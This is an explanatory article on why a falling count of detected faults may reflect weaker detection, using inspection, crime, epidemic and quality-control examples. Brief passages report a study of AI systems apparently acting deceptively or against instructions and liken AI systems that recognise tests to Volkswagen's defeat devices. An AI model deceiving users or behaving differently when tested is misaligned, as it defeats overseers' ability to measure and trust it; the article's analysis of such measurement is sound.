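# How to tell whether a falling count of detected faults reflects real improvement or weaker detection

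## Why a count of detected faults cannot show a trend by itself

A detected count is the number of faults that a checker finds and records in a given period. The checker may be a factory inspector, a tax auditor, an airport screener, a radiologist or a program that scans the records of an AI system. A fault is whatever the checker looks for, such as a defect, violation, error or incident. Organisations follow these counts because they are inexpensive and readily available, and often take a falling count as a sign of improvement. The count falls when fewer faults occur, but it also falls when just as many occur and the checker misses more of them. The two cases can produce the same figures.

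### What goes into a count

Suppose a parking warden works in a small town where drivers park 5,000 times a month. This is the *exposure*, or the amount of activity in which faults could occur. Drivers fail to pay for 4% of these stays. This is the *fault rate*, or the number of faults per unit of exposure. Multiplying the two gives the *true count* of 200 unpaid stays a month, whether or not anyone notices them.

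The warden walks only half the streets, so her *coverage*, the share of activity that she inspects at all, is 0.5. When she passes an unpaid car she spots it nine times in ten. This probability of detecting a fault, given that she inspects it, is her *sensitivity*, which machine-learning researchers call recall. On average she catches 200 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 90 non-payers. She also fines a few drivers who did pay, because their tickets had slipped off the dashboard. If she does so with one in 200 of the paid-up cars she passes, her *false-alarm rate*, the probability that she flags a sound item, is 0.005. The 2,400 paid-up cars on her streets then yield 12 wrong fines, and her book for the month shows 102. In general, and on average:

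detected count = true count × coverage × sensitivity + false alarms

true count = exposure × fault rate

For parked cars, *prevalence*, the share of items that contain a fault, equals the fault rate, because each driver has either paid or not. The two differ when one item can hold several faults. A page with three misprints, for example, counts as one faulty page but three faults. The formula also assumes that faults are spread evenly over the inspected and uninspected parts. If the warden knows where the non-payers park and walks those streets, she may cover half the streets but three-quarters of the faults, and three-quarters is then the coverage to use in the formula.

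*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example from auditing. An auditor has time to inspect 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8. One audit therefore catches a given deficient control with probability 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32, and three annual audits catch it with probability 0.686. An auditor who inspected 16 controls and detected each deficiency with probability 0.4 would also reach 0.32, so a reader could not tell from the results which auditor had done the work.

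Few real datasets supply most of these terms, but police records in England and Wales come close. Inspectors from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, sample incidents and check whether the force recorded a crime when it should have, as the Office for Statistics Regulation describes. According to HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, forces recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025. About 2.3% of these were false alarms, crimes that the forces had no need to record, and removing them leaves 5.19 million. The inspectors estimated the recording rate at 94.8%, so the true count was 5.19 / 0.948 = 5.47 million, and forces failed to record some 285,000 crimes. Even this "true" count omits crimes that nobody reported to the police. These are outside the system's coverage, so an audit of police files cannot find them.

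### One fall, several histories

Suppose that detections fall from 120 a month to 60. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the checker begin by inspecting everything, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and no false alarms. The true count in the first month was then 120 / 0.6 = 200. If sensitivity is still 0.6 in the later month, the true count has fallen to 100 and the improvement is real. If sensitivity has dropped to 0.3, the true count is 60 / 0.3 = 200 and nothing has improved. Other histories fit just as well:

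| What changed | Exposure | Fault rate | Coverage | Sensitivity | True count | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10,000 | 2% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Fault rate halves | 10,000 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Sensitivity halves | 10,000 | 2% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Coverage halves | 10,000 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Exposure halves | 5,000 | 2% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
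| Faults rise by half, sensitivity falls by two-thirds | 10,000 | 3% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 300 | 60 | 240 |

The detected count is 60 in every row after the first, while the number of missed faults ranges from 40 to 240. A longer run of monthly counts would not show whether faults had become rarer, because a gradual loss of sensitivity can lower the counts in the same way as a gradual fall in faults, and the counts alone do not measure sensitivity.

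### The fall as a sum

Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition, which gives each term its own share of the change. Once false alarms are out of the count,

change in ln(detected) = change in ln(exposure) + change in ln(fault rate) + change in ln(coverage) + change in ln(sensitivity)

Halving the count changes its natural logarithm by −0.69. In the second row of the table, all of that change comes from the fault rate, and in the third row it all comes from sensitivity. In the last row, the fault rate contributes +0.41 and sensitivity −1.10, which also sum to −0.69. Telling whether things got better therefore requires knowing how much each term changed.

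False alarms have to be subtracted first because they add to the count instead of multiplying it, and they matter most when faults are rare. Of the table's 10,000 items, 9,800 are sound, so a false-alarm rate of 0.6% produces about 59 false reports a month. A checker who learned to avoid them would reduce the recorded count by that amount while finding the same real faults.

A factor that stays constant does not affect the trend in the count, whatever its level. In its 2001 guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance, the CDC, the US public health agency, notes that a system with low sensitivity can still track trends if its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. The CDC also asks for a consistent source for the denominator of a rate, which amounts to measuring exposure the same way each time. Analysts can also detect a change in sensitivity without knowing its absolute level. *Rapid incidence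 estimation from SARS-CoV-2 genomes reveals decreased case detection in Europe* used virus genomes to estimate how infections rose and fell, up to an unknown constant factor. Comparing those estimates with testing data was enough to show that detection fell in the summer of 2020.

The first months of the COVID-19 pandemic also show how much a change in detection can affect a count. *Robust estimates of the true (population) infection rate for COVID-19* estimates that cumulative infections in 15 developed countries rose from 16.8 million on 28 March 2020 to 49.7 million on 31 August, and that the share captured by official figures rose from 2.6% to 16.1%. Multiplying infections by the share captured shows that confirmed cases grew about 18-fold. The natural logarithm of that growth is 2.91, of which 1.09 comes from growth in infections and 1.82 from better detection. On this scale, better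 detection accounts for more than three-fifths of the apparent growth, although the split is rough because the margin of error on the August detection rate runs from 9.2% to 23.1%.

*Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* uses testing effort as a stand-in for detection. It subtracts the growth rate of testing from the growth rate of reported cases and treats the remainder as the growth rate of infections. If cases grow by 5% a day and tests by 3%, the estimated growth in infections is 2%. This is the logarithmic sum rearranged, and it is sound if the detection rate rises in proportion to the number of tests. The 15-country estimates give some reason to doubt that it does, because they show no significant correlation between tests per 1,000 people and the detection rate in either April or August. The sample is small, and a comparison between countries is not a comparison over time,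 but the result suggests that hours worked or tests run are a poor substitute for measuring what a checker actually finds.

### When better detection raises the count

In the reverse of this example, 200 faults occur every month, and a new training course raises the inspectors' sensitivity from 0.3 to 0.6. The count doubles from 60 to 120, although the product is no worse than before.

Police-recorded violence in England and Wales has increased greatly since 2015, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) attributes mainly to better recording. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, estimates that forces recorded 66.9% of the violent crimes reported to them in 2014 and 93.6% in 2023–25. If the public had reported the same number of violent crimes in both periods, this change alone would have raised the count by 40%. ONS also reports that violence fell by 36% over about the same decade in the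 Crime Survey for England and Wales. The survey interviews a sample of residents about their experience of crime, so it does not depend on police recording.

However, the recording rate contributes +0.34 and the surveyed fall −0.45, which together would leave the count about 10% lower, not higher, so something else must have changed too. More victims may have come forward, the rules may have come to count more incidents as violence, or the trend in violence may have been different among people whom the survey leaves out, such as children and residents of care homes. A rule change can alter a count quickly. After the Home Office clarified in April 2025 when a theft from a shop becomes a robbery, recorded robbery of businesses rose by 67% in a year. Total robbery rose by 10%, even though robbery of individuals fell by 7%.

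Detection can also improve without anyone working harder. *The risks of learning* (Gervasi, Brøseth and colleagues, 2014) simulated a wildlife survey that counts breeding sites such as dens or nests. Wardens find a new site with some fixed probability, but once they have found it they return every year and never miss it again. As the list of known sites grows, the wardens see a larger share of the population with the same effort. The simulated population shrank by 5% a year, yet the counts showed it growing for the first 6 to 13 years, depending on how easily wardens found a new site. The counts began to follow the true trend only when the wardens knew most of the sites. The researchers found the same pattern in Scandinavian wolverine monitoring, where early counts showed apparent growth of up to 40% in a single year and remained biased until at least 2005.

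Counts of AI incidents raise the same difficulty, and exposure is also changing fast. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical review, for 149 documented incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety assurance. That may be true, but the figures cannot establish it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw counts combine people's readiness to notice and report incidents, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per unit of use. A 2.4-fold increase in use would produce the whole rise even if the other two factors stayed the same. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to separate these factors by dividing incident counts by proxies for exposure and using Google search trends to gauge public attention.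 Companies' own disclosures are also biased because firms that invest more in detection find more violations, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) gives figures that help separate growth in incidents from growth in reporting. It collected posts on the social network X in which users showed AI systems apparently acting deceptively or against instructions, and used a language model to score how convincing each post was. Credible, distinct incidents rose from 65 in the first month (October to November 2025) to 319 in the last (February to March 2026), a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed a looser first filter rose 1.7-fold. If that smaller increase measures the growth in people's readiness to post, a roughly 2.9-fold increase in incidents remains. This still includes growth in the use of AI systems, any change in their behaviour, and perhaps a habit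 of attaching better screenshots. The correction may also remove too much, because real incidents are one reason people post.

### Chance, detection and the true rate

A count of detected faults can fall by chance, because detection changed, or because the true fault rate changed. Chance is usually the easiest to check. If faults arise independently of one another, a monthly count of about 120 varies by roughly its square root, 11, and the drop to 60 is about 4.5 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a very poor explanation. But the test result would be the same whether the fault rate or the sensitivity of detection had halved. A statistically significant fall in the count is therefore no evidence of a fall in faults until someone has ruled out or corrected for a change in detection.

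Changes in detection can also add enough noise to a count to hide a real trend. *Improving Aquatic Warbler Population Assessments by Accounting for Imperfect Detection* simulated ten years of bird surveys in which the population changed by 20%. Raw counts showed a significant trend in only 9% of the simulations, compared with 68% for a model that used repeated visits to estimate detection.

Telling whether detection changed requires evidence from outside the count, such as planting known faults and seeing how many the checker finds. The CDC lists heightened awareness, new diagnostic tests and new surveillance methods among the things that change sensitivity, and notes that outbreak investigators often begin by looking for such artefacts before they treat a rise in cases as real. Even the true number of faults can't show whether the fault rate changed without a measure of exposure, such as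 the number of units made. A factory that makes half as many units at the same fault rate will have half as many faults.

Mistakes in either direction do harm. A manager who takes weaker detection for improvement believes that 40 faults a month are getting past the inspectors when 140 are, and may therefore cut the inspection budget, which lowers the count again. In one of Gervasi and colleagues' scenarios, the population had shrunk by 30% over seven years before the counts first showed a decline. The opposite mistake, treating a real improvement as slack inspection, leads the manager to reprimand inspectors who have fewer faults to find, or to abandon the change in production that removed those faults.

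Rising counts can mislead in a similar way, because an organisation that starts to look harder for faults will appear to get worse. Before HMICFRS finished its first audit of crime recording, the UK government said that a rise in recorded crime should be welcome if it came from more accurate recording or from more victims coming forward. The inspectorate had begun the audit in 2014 because it was concerned about how performance targets were affecting the quality of recording. A police force under pressure to lower its figures can prevent crime or record less of it, and recording less is much easier.

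## How detection weakens without anyone noticing

Detection usually weakens as a side effect of another change. A budget cut leaves fewer inspectors, a new rule requires them to record less, or the people being inspected learn what the test covers. The count then falls for reasons unrelated to the number of faults, although most of these changes show up elsewhere in the data.

### Less searching

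The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and cites employers for violations. According to OSHA's *2016 enforcement summary*, recorded violations fell by 25% between fiscal years 2012 and 2016, from 78,723 to 58,702. Inspections fell by 22%, from 40,961 to 31,948.

The *yield per inspection*, the average number of violations found per inspection, fell only from 1.92 to 1.84. On a logarithmic scale, the count of violations fell by 0.29 and the number of inspections by 0.25, so the drop in inspections accounts for about 85% of the fall in violations. A brief interruption can also lower the count. OSHA recorded 67,680 violations in 2014 and estimates that it would have recorded about 71,000 if a government shutdown had not stopped work for 16 days.

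Yield is a good first diagnostic because most organisations already hold both numbers. However, it depends on how many faults the inspected sites have, how well inspectors detect them, and which sites they choose. OSHA's programmed inspections, which target industries with known hazards, fell by 45% over those four years, while inspections prompted by complaints, injuries and referrals rose by 7%. *OSHA Inspections Fall to 20-Year Low in Fiscal 2016* reports that the share of inspections finding at least one violation rose from 69% to 74% in the last year. If OSHA mainly dropped the visits least likely to find anything, the yield should have risen. A flat yield could then hide some real improvement or some loss of thoroughness.

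A falling yield is harder to interpret. At the US Environmental Protection Agency, inspections fell by 33% between 2007 and 2018 and new enforcement cases by 52%, according to its Office of Inspector General's *EPA’s Compliance Monitoring Activities, Enforcement Actions, and Enforcement Results Generally Declined* (2020). The yield dropped from 24 cases per 100 inspections to 17. On a logarithmic scale, fewer inspections account for a little over half of the fall in cases. The rest could mean that companies complied better, that inspectors noticed less, or that officials opened fewer cases about what inspectors did notice. Some cases also begin with a tip or a company's own report, so a change in the number of either would alter the yield without any change in inspection.

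The meaning of "an inspection" has to stay the same as well. The US Department of Labor's *20th Century OSHA Enforcement Data* describes how OSHA introduced "records-review-only" inspections in the early 1980s. The number of inspections rose while violations fell, so anyone who measured effort by the number of inspections would have thought OSHA was searching harder. In October 1994 a change in paperwork had the opposite effect. Under a new scheme for construction sites, an inspector who found nothing wrong filled in one form for the general contractor and none for the subcontractors. Partly because of this, reported construction inspections fell by 42% in a year. Inspection hours would have been a steadier measure of effort than the number of inspections, since the average safety inspection grew from 16 or 17 hours in the early 1990s to between 20 and 26 later in the decade.

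OSHA's inspections fell again, from 34,625 in 2024 to 30,273 in 2025, according to its *current enforcement summary*. *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*, from the law firm Jones Walker, quotes a letter from Democratic senators that compares April to September 2025 with the same months of 2024. Inspections fell by 20% and wilful violations by 42%, so wilful violations per inspection fell by about 28%. Some of that drop may reflect delay, because inspectors have up to six months to issue a citation and the counts for recent months are too low at first. Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* cites a calculation by the AFL-CIO, the US trade-union federation, that OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, which is about 0.5% of workplaces a year.

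### Changed rules and thresholds

An organisation can also lower its count by changing what qualifies as a fault. In November 1995 OSHA told its inspectors to stop citing most employers who hadn't displayed the official safety poster, and to give them a poster instead. Poster violations fell from almost 1,000 in 1994 to fewer than 30 in 1996, according to the Department of Labor.

The government also shut down in November 1995, and inspections fell by roughly 40% between 1994 and 1996. If poster violations had fallen only in step with inspections, nearly 600 would have remained. They stayed below 30 a year even when inspections recovered, which suggests that the rule, not the shutdown, caused the drop. But posters were a tiny part of the roughly 140,000 violations OSHA cited each year in the early 1990s, so they explain almost none of the fall in the total. The same instruction also relaxed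 citations for missing written safety programmes, which may have mattered more.

Rule changes had a much larger effect on the national count of workplace injuries, which relies on logs that employers keep under OSHA's rules. Friedman and Forst, whose findings appeared on the public-health blog The Pump Handle (2007), attributed 2 million of a 2.4 million decline in reported injuries and illnesses (83%) to changes in those rules. Wiatrowski (2004), in *Occupational injury and illness*, also warned that new rules in 2002 made earlier and later figures hard to compare.

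A step in the count at the date of a rule change is good evidence that the change affected the count, but the size of the step also includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. A safer method is to have staff classify one batch of cases under both the old rule and the new one, then use the ratio of the two counts to join the two series. This only works for announced changes. If an inspector gradually raises her threshold for writing up a fault, the count falls gradually, which looks like improvement.

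### Faults that have become rare

Sensitivity can fall even when the inspectors, the rules and the hours stay the same. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave observers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often the target appeared. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Lapses of attention do not obviously explain this *low-prevalence effect*, because the images in such tasks stay in view until the observer moves on.

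Later experiments found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it even in trained radiologists and US airport security officers. Targets can be even rarer in real screening than in the laboratory. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the prevalence of cancer in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but real targets can also be hard to see, so these figures don't show how many of the misses are due to rarity.

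There are two main explanations, and both may be right. One is that observers who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one, so they detect only the most visible or typical examples, as *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* describes. The other is that a long run of empty images gets observers into the habit of answering "absent" so quickly that they sometimes do so before they have noticed the target, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. Stricter standards should reduce false alarms along with correct detections, while the habit should shorten the time spent on each cleared item. A manager could check ordinary inspection records for either effect.

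The effect reinforces itself. When a factory really does reduce its faults, its inspectors see fewer of them, become worse at spotting those that remain, and report a fall larger than the true one. At the laboratory detection rates, inspectors checking 10,000 items would find 4,650 of the 5,000 faults at 50% prevalence, but only 70 of the 100 faults at 1% prevalence. The count would fall 66-fold when faults had fallen only 50-fold. Management may then cut inspection because the problem seems solved, and if faults start to return, the inspectors will be out of practice at finding them.

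In this example the effect exaggerates a real improvement. The drop in sensitivity from 93% to 70% would by itself lower the count by only a quarter. But rarity can also lower the count when nothing has improved. Suppose inspectors check 200 suspicious items, half of them faulty, and then have to check another 9,800 items that are all sound. There are still 100 faults, but prevalence has dropped from 50% to 1%. At the laboratory rates, the inspectors now find 70 faults instead of 93.

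The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was to include short bursts in which targets were common and observers were told whether they had answered correctly. These bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they made observers more willing to report a target.

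### Tests that have used up their bugs

Software testers often run the same tests on every new version of a program. The tests find bugs, programmers fix them, and the next run finds fewer. Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, called this the pesticide paradox and wrote that each method of finding bugs leaves behind "a residue of subtler bugs" that it cannot catch. He added that fixing the bugs that are found doesn't necessarily make software better over time, because programs also become more complex.

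Suppose a program contains 240 bugs and a fixed set of tests can reach 160 of them. Each round of testing finds half of the reachable bugs that remain, and the programmers fix them all. The first four rounds find 80, 40, 20 and 10 bugs. By the start of the fourth round, 100 bugs are left, so the true number has fallen by 58% while the count has fallen by 88%. The sensitivity of the tests has dropped from 33% to 10%, although the tests have not changed. If new features had added 140 bugs that the tests could not reach by then, the fourth round would still have found 10, even though the program contained as many bugs as at the start.

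Unlike an inspector who has grown used to faults being rare, the tests still catch the bugs they were written to catch, so they can show whether an old bug has come back. But they don't measure how many bugs of other kinds exist. The remedy is to write new tests without copying the old ones, preferably based on how people use the program. If the new tests find many bugs in a version that passed the old ones, the old tests were becoming less able to find the bugs that remained.

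### Adaptation by those under inspection

A company that knows how an inspector will test its product can design the product to pass. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with defeat devices, software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen models on roads with portable measuring equipment. Both models had met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

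The laboratory test had almost no chance of detecting this fault, and repeating it would not have helped. The fault became visible only when somebody measured the cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test and found a gap between those results and the laboratory's. AI systems that can tell when someone is testing them present a similar problem.

Inspectors seldom have the means to catch this kind of cheating by themselves. In *Detecting Corporate Environmental Cheating*, Kakade and Haber (2020) point out that most agencies have wide legal powers to demand information but lack the resources to use them well. They propose making companies monitor and report their own emissions. Their example is shipping, where stricter limits on sulphur dioxide took effect in January 2020 and a ship can save a good deal of money by ignoring them. Such savings help to identify where cheating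 is likely. But self-monitoring only partly solves the problem, because a company willing to fit a defeat device may also be willing to falsify a log. The reports would need some check that the company does not control.

### Reports that never reach the count

Many faults enter a count only after several people have passed them on. Suppose workers report 80% of injuries to a supervisor, supervisors log 80% of those reports, and head office receives 80% of the logs. The count then includes 51% of injuries. If each share slips to 70%, the count includes only 34%, and recorded injuries fall by a third. The people involved may not notice, because each sees only a small change. The police forces that failed to record about a third of the violent crimes reported to them in 2014 were losing reports at one such stage.

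Incentives can affect any of these stages. OSHA used citations as a measure of its own performance until 1994, when its head ended the practice because employers complained that inspectors were chasing quotas. The change may have been sensible, but it removed a reason for inspectors to record violations. The Department of Labor thinks it probably contributed to the later fall in recorded violations.

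Serious cases are harder to ignore than minor ones, so weaker detection can shrink the minor cases' share of the count. From 2012 to 2016, OSHA's "other-than-serious" violations fell by 34% and serious ones by 25%, while wilful and repeat violations rose slightly. Inspectors may have stopped recording minor violations, but a shift from programmed inspections to those prompted by complaints and injuries could also have produced this pattern. Separating the two explanations would require comparing inspections of the same type.

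To try to close these gaps, OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2016) required employers in certain industries to submit their injury records electronically, and changed the rules on how employers tell workers to report injuries. Ten years later, the Labor Department's inspector general was still pointing to missing employer data, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). The AFL-CIO calls under-reporting widespread and estimates that US private industry has 5.0 to 7.5 million injuries and illnesses a year. The width of that range shows how little anyone knows about the missing reports. To judge a trend, it would be more useful to know how the share of injuries and illnesses that get reported has changed.

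The checks below go from the cheapest comparisons, which need only existing records, to those that require new inspections or measurements.

| Mechanism | Trace in the data | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Less searching | Count and inspections fall together; yield per inspection stays about level | Compare yield by type of inspection, and per hour as well as per visit |
| Changed rules or thresholds | A step at a known date, confined to the affected category | Classify the same batch of cases under the old and new rules |
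| Reports discouraged or lost | Minor cases fall faster than serious ones | Trace a sample of known cases through each stage of reporting |
| Faults that have become rare | False alarms fall too; less time per cleared item; only typical faults found | Plant known faults at a realistic rate, or re-inspect cleared items |
| Exhausted tests | Finds dwindle towards zero while users still report bugs | Run newly written tests on a version that passed the old ones |
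| Adaptation by those inspected | Good results on the official test, poor results elsewhere | Measure without warning, in conditions that do not resemble the test |

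## Correcting the count for chance, volume and inspection error

Statistical quality control, the set of methods manufacturers use to monitor production, includes a test for chance variation, an adjustment for exposure and a correction for inspection error. Most organisations already keep the records needed for the test and the adjustment. The correction also requires the inspectors' error rates, which someone has to measure separately.

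### Control charts for counts

A control chart is a graph of successive results, with a centre line at their usual level and a limit on either side. Chen, Chang and Chen (2011), in *The Application of Multinomial Control Charts for Inspection Error*, distinguish chance variation, which is small and unavoidable, from assignable variation, which has a particular cause that somebody can find and remove. The limits mark how far chance alone is likely to move a result, so a point outside them is a signal to look for an assignable cause.

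The chart for counts, known as the c-chart, assumes that faults follow a Poisson distribution. This describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) therefore sets the limits at

mean ± 3 × √mean

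For a mean of 120 a month, the standard deviation is 10.95 and the limits are about 87 and 153. A count of 60 is far below the lower limit. Lecture notes by Maghsoodloo give a false-signal rate of about 27 in 10,000 points, or roughly one every 31 years for monthly counts.

When exposure varies, the u-chart plots faults per unit of exposure instead. If *k* is the month's exposure, the limits are

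mean rate ± 3 × √(mean rate / k)

Suppose the usual 120 faults come from 10,000 units, or 12 per thousand. With *k* = 10 (thousand units), the limits are 8.7 and 15.3 per thousand. Sixty faults in 10,000 units is 6 per thousand, a clear signal because it is below the lower limit. But if the factory made only 5,000 units that month, the limits widen to 7.4 and 16.6, and 60 faults is 12 per thousand, the usual rate.

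According to SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts*, these limits are valid only if faults occur independently and in proportion to exposure. If faults come in groups of four because a badly set machine spoils four items before anyone resets it, a mean of 120 represents only 30 independent events. The standard deviation rises to 4 × √30 = 21.9 and the limits widen to 54 and 186, so a count of 60 is no longer a signal. An analyst can check these assumptions by seeing whether the variance of past counts is close to their mean.

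The c-chart is also slow to detect gradual change. If the expected count fell by 2% a month from 120, it would not drop below the lower limit of 87 until the sixteenth month. When the mean is below nine, the lower limit is negative, so even a count of zero falls within the limits.

Manufacturers with very few faults can instead chart the number of good items between consecutive faulty ones. *Optimal control limits for cumulative count of conforming charts* (2003) points out that inspection errors may change what such a chart means and where its limits should be set. If one item in 1,000 is faulty and inspectors find half of the faults, the average gap between detected faults is 2,000 items instead of 1,000, and the process would appear twice as good as it is.

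Neither a signal on the chart nor the scatter of the counts shows whether production or inspection changed. If the true count follows a Poisson distribution and inspectors detect each fault independently with the same probability, the detected count also follows a Poisson distribution. Halving the true mean therefore has the same effect on the average and month-to-month scatter of detected faults as halving the detection probability.

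Updating the chart can hide a loss of sensitivity. If managers recalculate the centre line after a sustained fall to 60, the new limits are 37 and 83. If sensitivity later recovers, the count will return to 120 and the chart will signal a deterioration, even though production has not changed.

### How inspection errors change the apparent rate

Inspectors also flag some sound items. Let *p* be the true share of faulty items, Se the sensitivity, and Sp the *specificity*, which is the probability that an inspector passes a sound item, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Inspectors flag a share Se of the faulty items and a share 1 − Sp of the sound ones, so the share of all items that they flag is

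apparent rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The table applies this to 10,000 items with a specificity of 0.99:

| Case | True rate | Sensitivity | Faults found | False alarms | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 0.6 | 120 | 98 | 2.18% |
| Sensitivity halves | 2% | 0.3 | 60 | 98 | 1.58% |
| Fault rate halves | 1% | 0.6 | 60 | 99 | 1.59% |

Weaker detection and better production again give almost the same apparent rate. False alarms make either change harder to notice, because the apparent rate falls by only 28%, from 2.18% to 1.58%, when inspectors find half as many real faults. With 10,000 items a month, the usual three-standard-deviation limits around 2.18% are 1.74% and 2.62%, so a fall to 1.58% counts as a signal. With 1,000 items, the limits widen to 0.79% and 3.57%, and the same fall is within them.

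Ordinary control charts don't account for inspection errors. In 1980, Case, an industrial engineer, examined how these errors affect the p-chart, which plots the share of faulty items, and proposed a version that compensates for them. According to Chen and colleagues, he got the best results by calculating ordinary limits for the true fault rate, then converting them with the apparent-rate formula. He also considered error rates that change with the fault rate, as they do when inspectors get worse at finding faults as faults become rarer.

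Chen and colleagues give an example of a chart that doesn't correct for inspection error. A factory sorts samples of 300 items into three grades of translucence, whose true shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. Inspectors misclassify 10% of each outer grade as the middle grade, and 5% of the middle grade as each outer grade, so the apparent shares are 13%, 74% and 13%. A chart designed to give false signals 5% of the time gave them 65% of the time, although production had not changed. Adjusting the expected shares for inspection error reduced this rate to 4.4%. Adjusting the observed counts instead reduced it only to 18.7%, probably because this also magnifies the chance variation in them.

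All these corrections need known, up-to-date error rates. If a chart is adjusted for a sensitivity of 0.6 and sensitivity drops to 0.3, the chart will still signal a change, and someone who trusts the adjustment may be more willing to credit the production line with an improvement.

### Working back to the true rate

The apparent-rate formula can also be solved for *p*. In medicine, Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is

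p = (apparent rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In other words, the analyst subtracts the false-alarm rate from the apparent rate, then divides by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. At the starting point in the table, this gives (0.0218 − 0.01) / (0.6 − 0.01) = 2%. After sensitivity halves, it gives (0.0158 − 0.01) / (0.3 − 0.01), which is also 2%. The correction removes the false improvement, but only if the analyst knows that sensitivity has changed. The following estimates all start from the same apparent rate of 1.58%:

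| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% | −1.5% |

The estimate is unstable here because the true rate is close to the false-alarm rate. Of the 158 flagged items, 98 are sound, so a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate greatly changes what is left after the subtraction. The division then magnifies chance variation. In a sample of 10,000 items, the 95% margin of error on the estimate of 2% is about 0.8 percentage points. With 1,000 items it is about 2.7 points, which is larger than the estimate itself. If sensitivity equalled the false-alarm rate, inspectors would flag faulty and sound items equally often, and the formula would involve division by zero.

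The Bristol Vaccine Centre's statistical software documentation notes that the estimator works only when the apparent rate lies between the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity, and that exact values for sensitivity and specificity are very hard to obtain. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* treats an estimate below zero as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. A negative estimate may be due to chance in a small sample, or the assumed false-alarm rate may be out of date. Rounding the estimate up to zero and reporting a perfect record would hide the second possibility.

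If a reliable second check exists, it is better to apply it to every flagged item and discard the false alarms. In the example, this leaves 60 confirmed faults, and dividing by 10,000 × 0.3 again gives 2%. The margin of error shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.5 percentage points, and the calculation no longer uses the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity must still be known, and it can't be estimated from the flagged items alone because the missed faults are among the unflagged ones.

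### Errors in acceptance sampling

Many buyers use *acceptance sampling*. They inspect only a sample from each delivery, or lot, and accept the whole lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of faulty items. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) points out that the purpose of this method is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate its error rate. The number of rejected lots is therefore an even less direct measure of quality than the number of faults.

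Acceptance sampling theory long assumed that inspectors make no errors, although *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974) described the evidence to the contrary as considerable. Case, Bennett and others worked out the effects of inspection errors in the 1970s. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, illustrate these effects with an example in which each lot contains 4,000 items. Inspectors check a sample of 150 and accept the lot if they find five or fewer faulty items. Khan and Duffuaa compare perfect inspection with inspection that misses 15% of faults, flags 1% of sound items, or does both.

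In their example, missed faults raise the *average outgoing quality*, which is the share of items still faulty after inspection. False alarms lower it because they lead buyers to reject more lots and inspect them in full, which takes extra work. The two errors can also cancel out in the apparent fault rate. If inspectors miss 15% of faults and flag 1% of sound items, the apparent rate equals the true rate when 6.25% of items are faulty.

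The table extends the example to lower sensitivities. Each lot contains 200 faulty items (5%), and there are no false alarms. When a lot fails, the inspectors check the rest of it with the same sensitivity and replace the faulty items they find.

| Sensitivity | Chance of accepting the lot | Average faults found per lot | Average faults left per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23% | 155 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 38% | 107 | 93 |
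| 0.6 | 70% | 39 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 4 | 196 |

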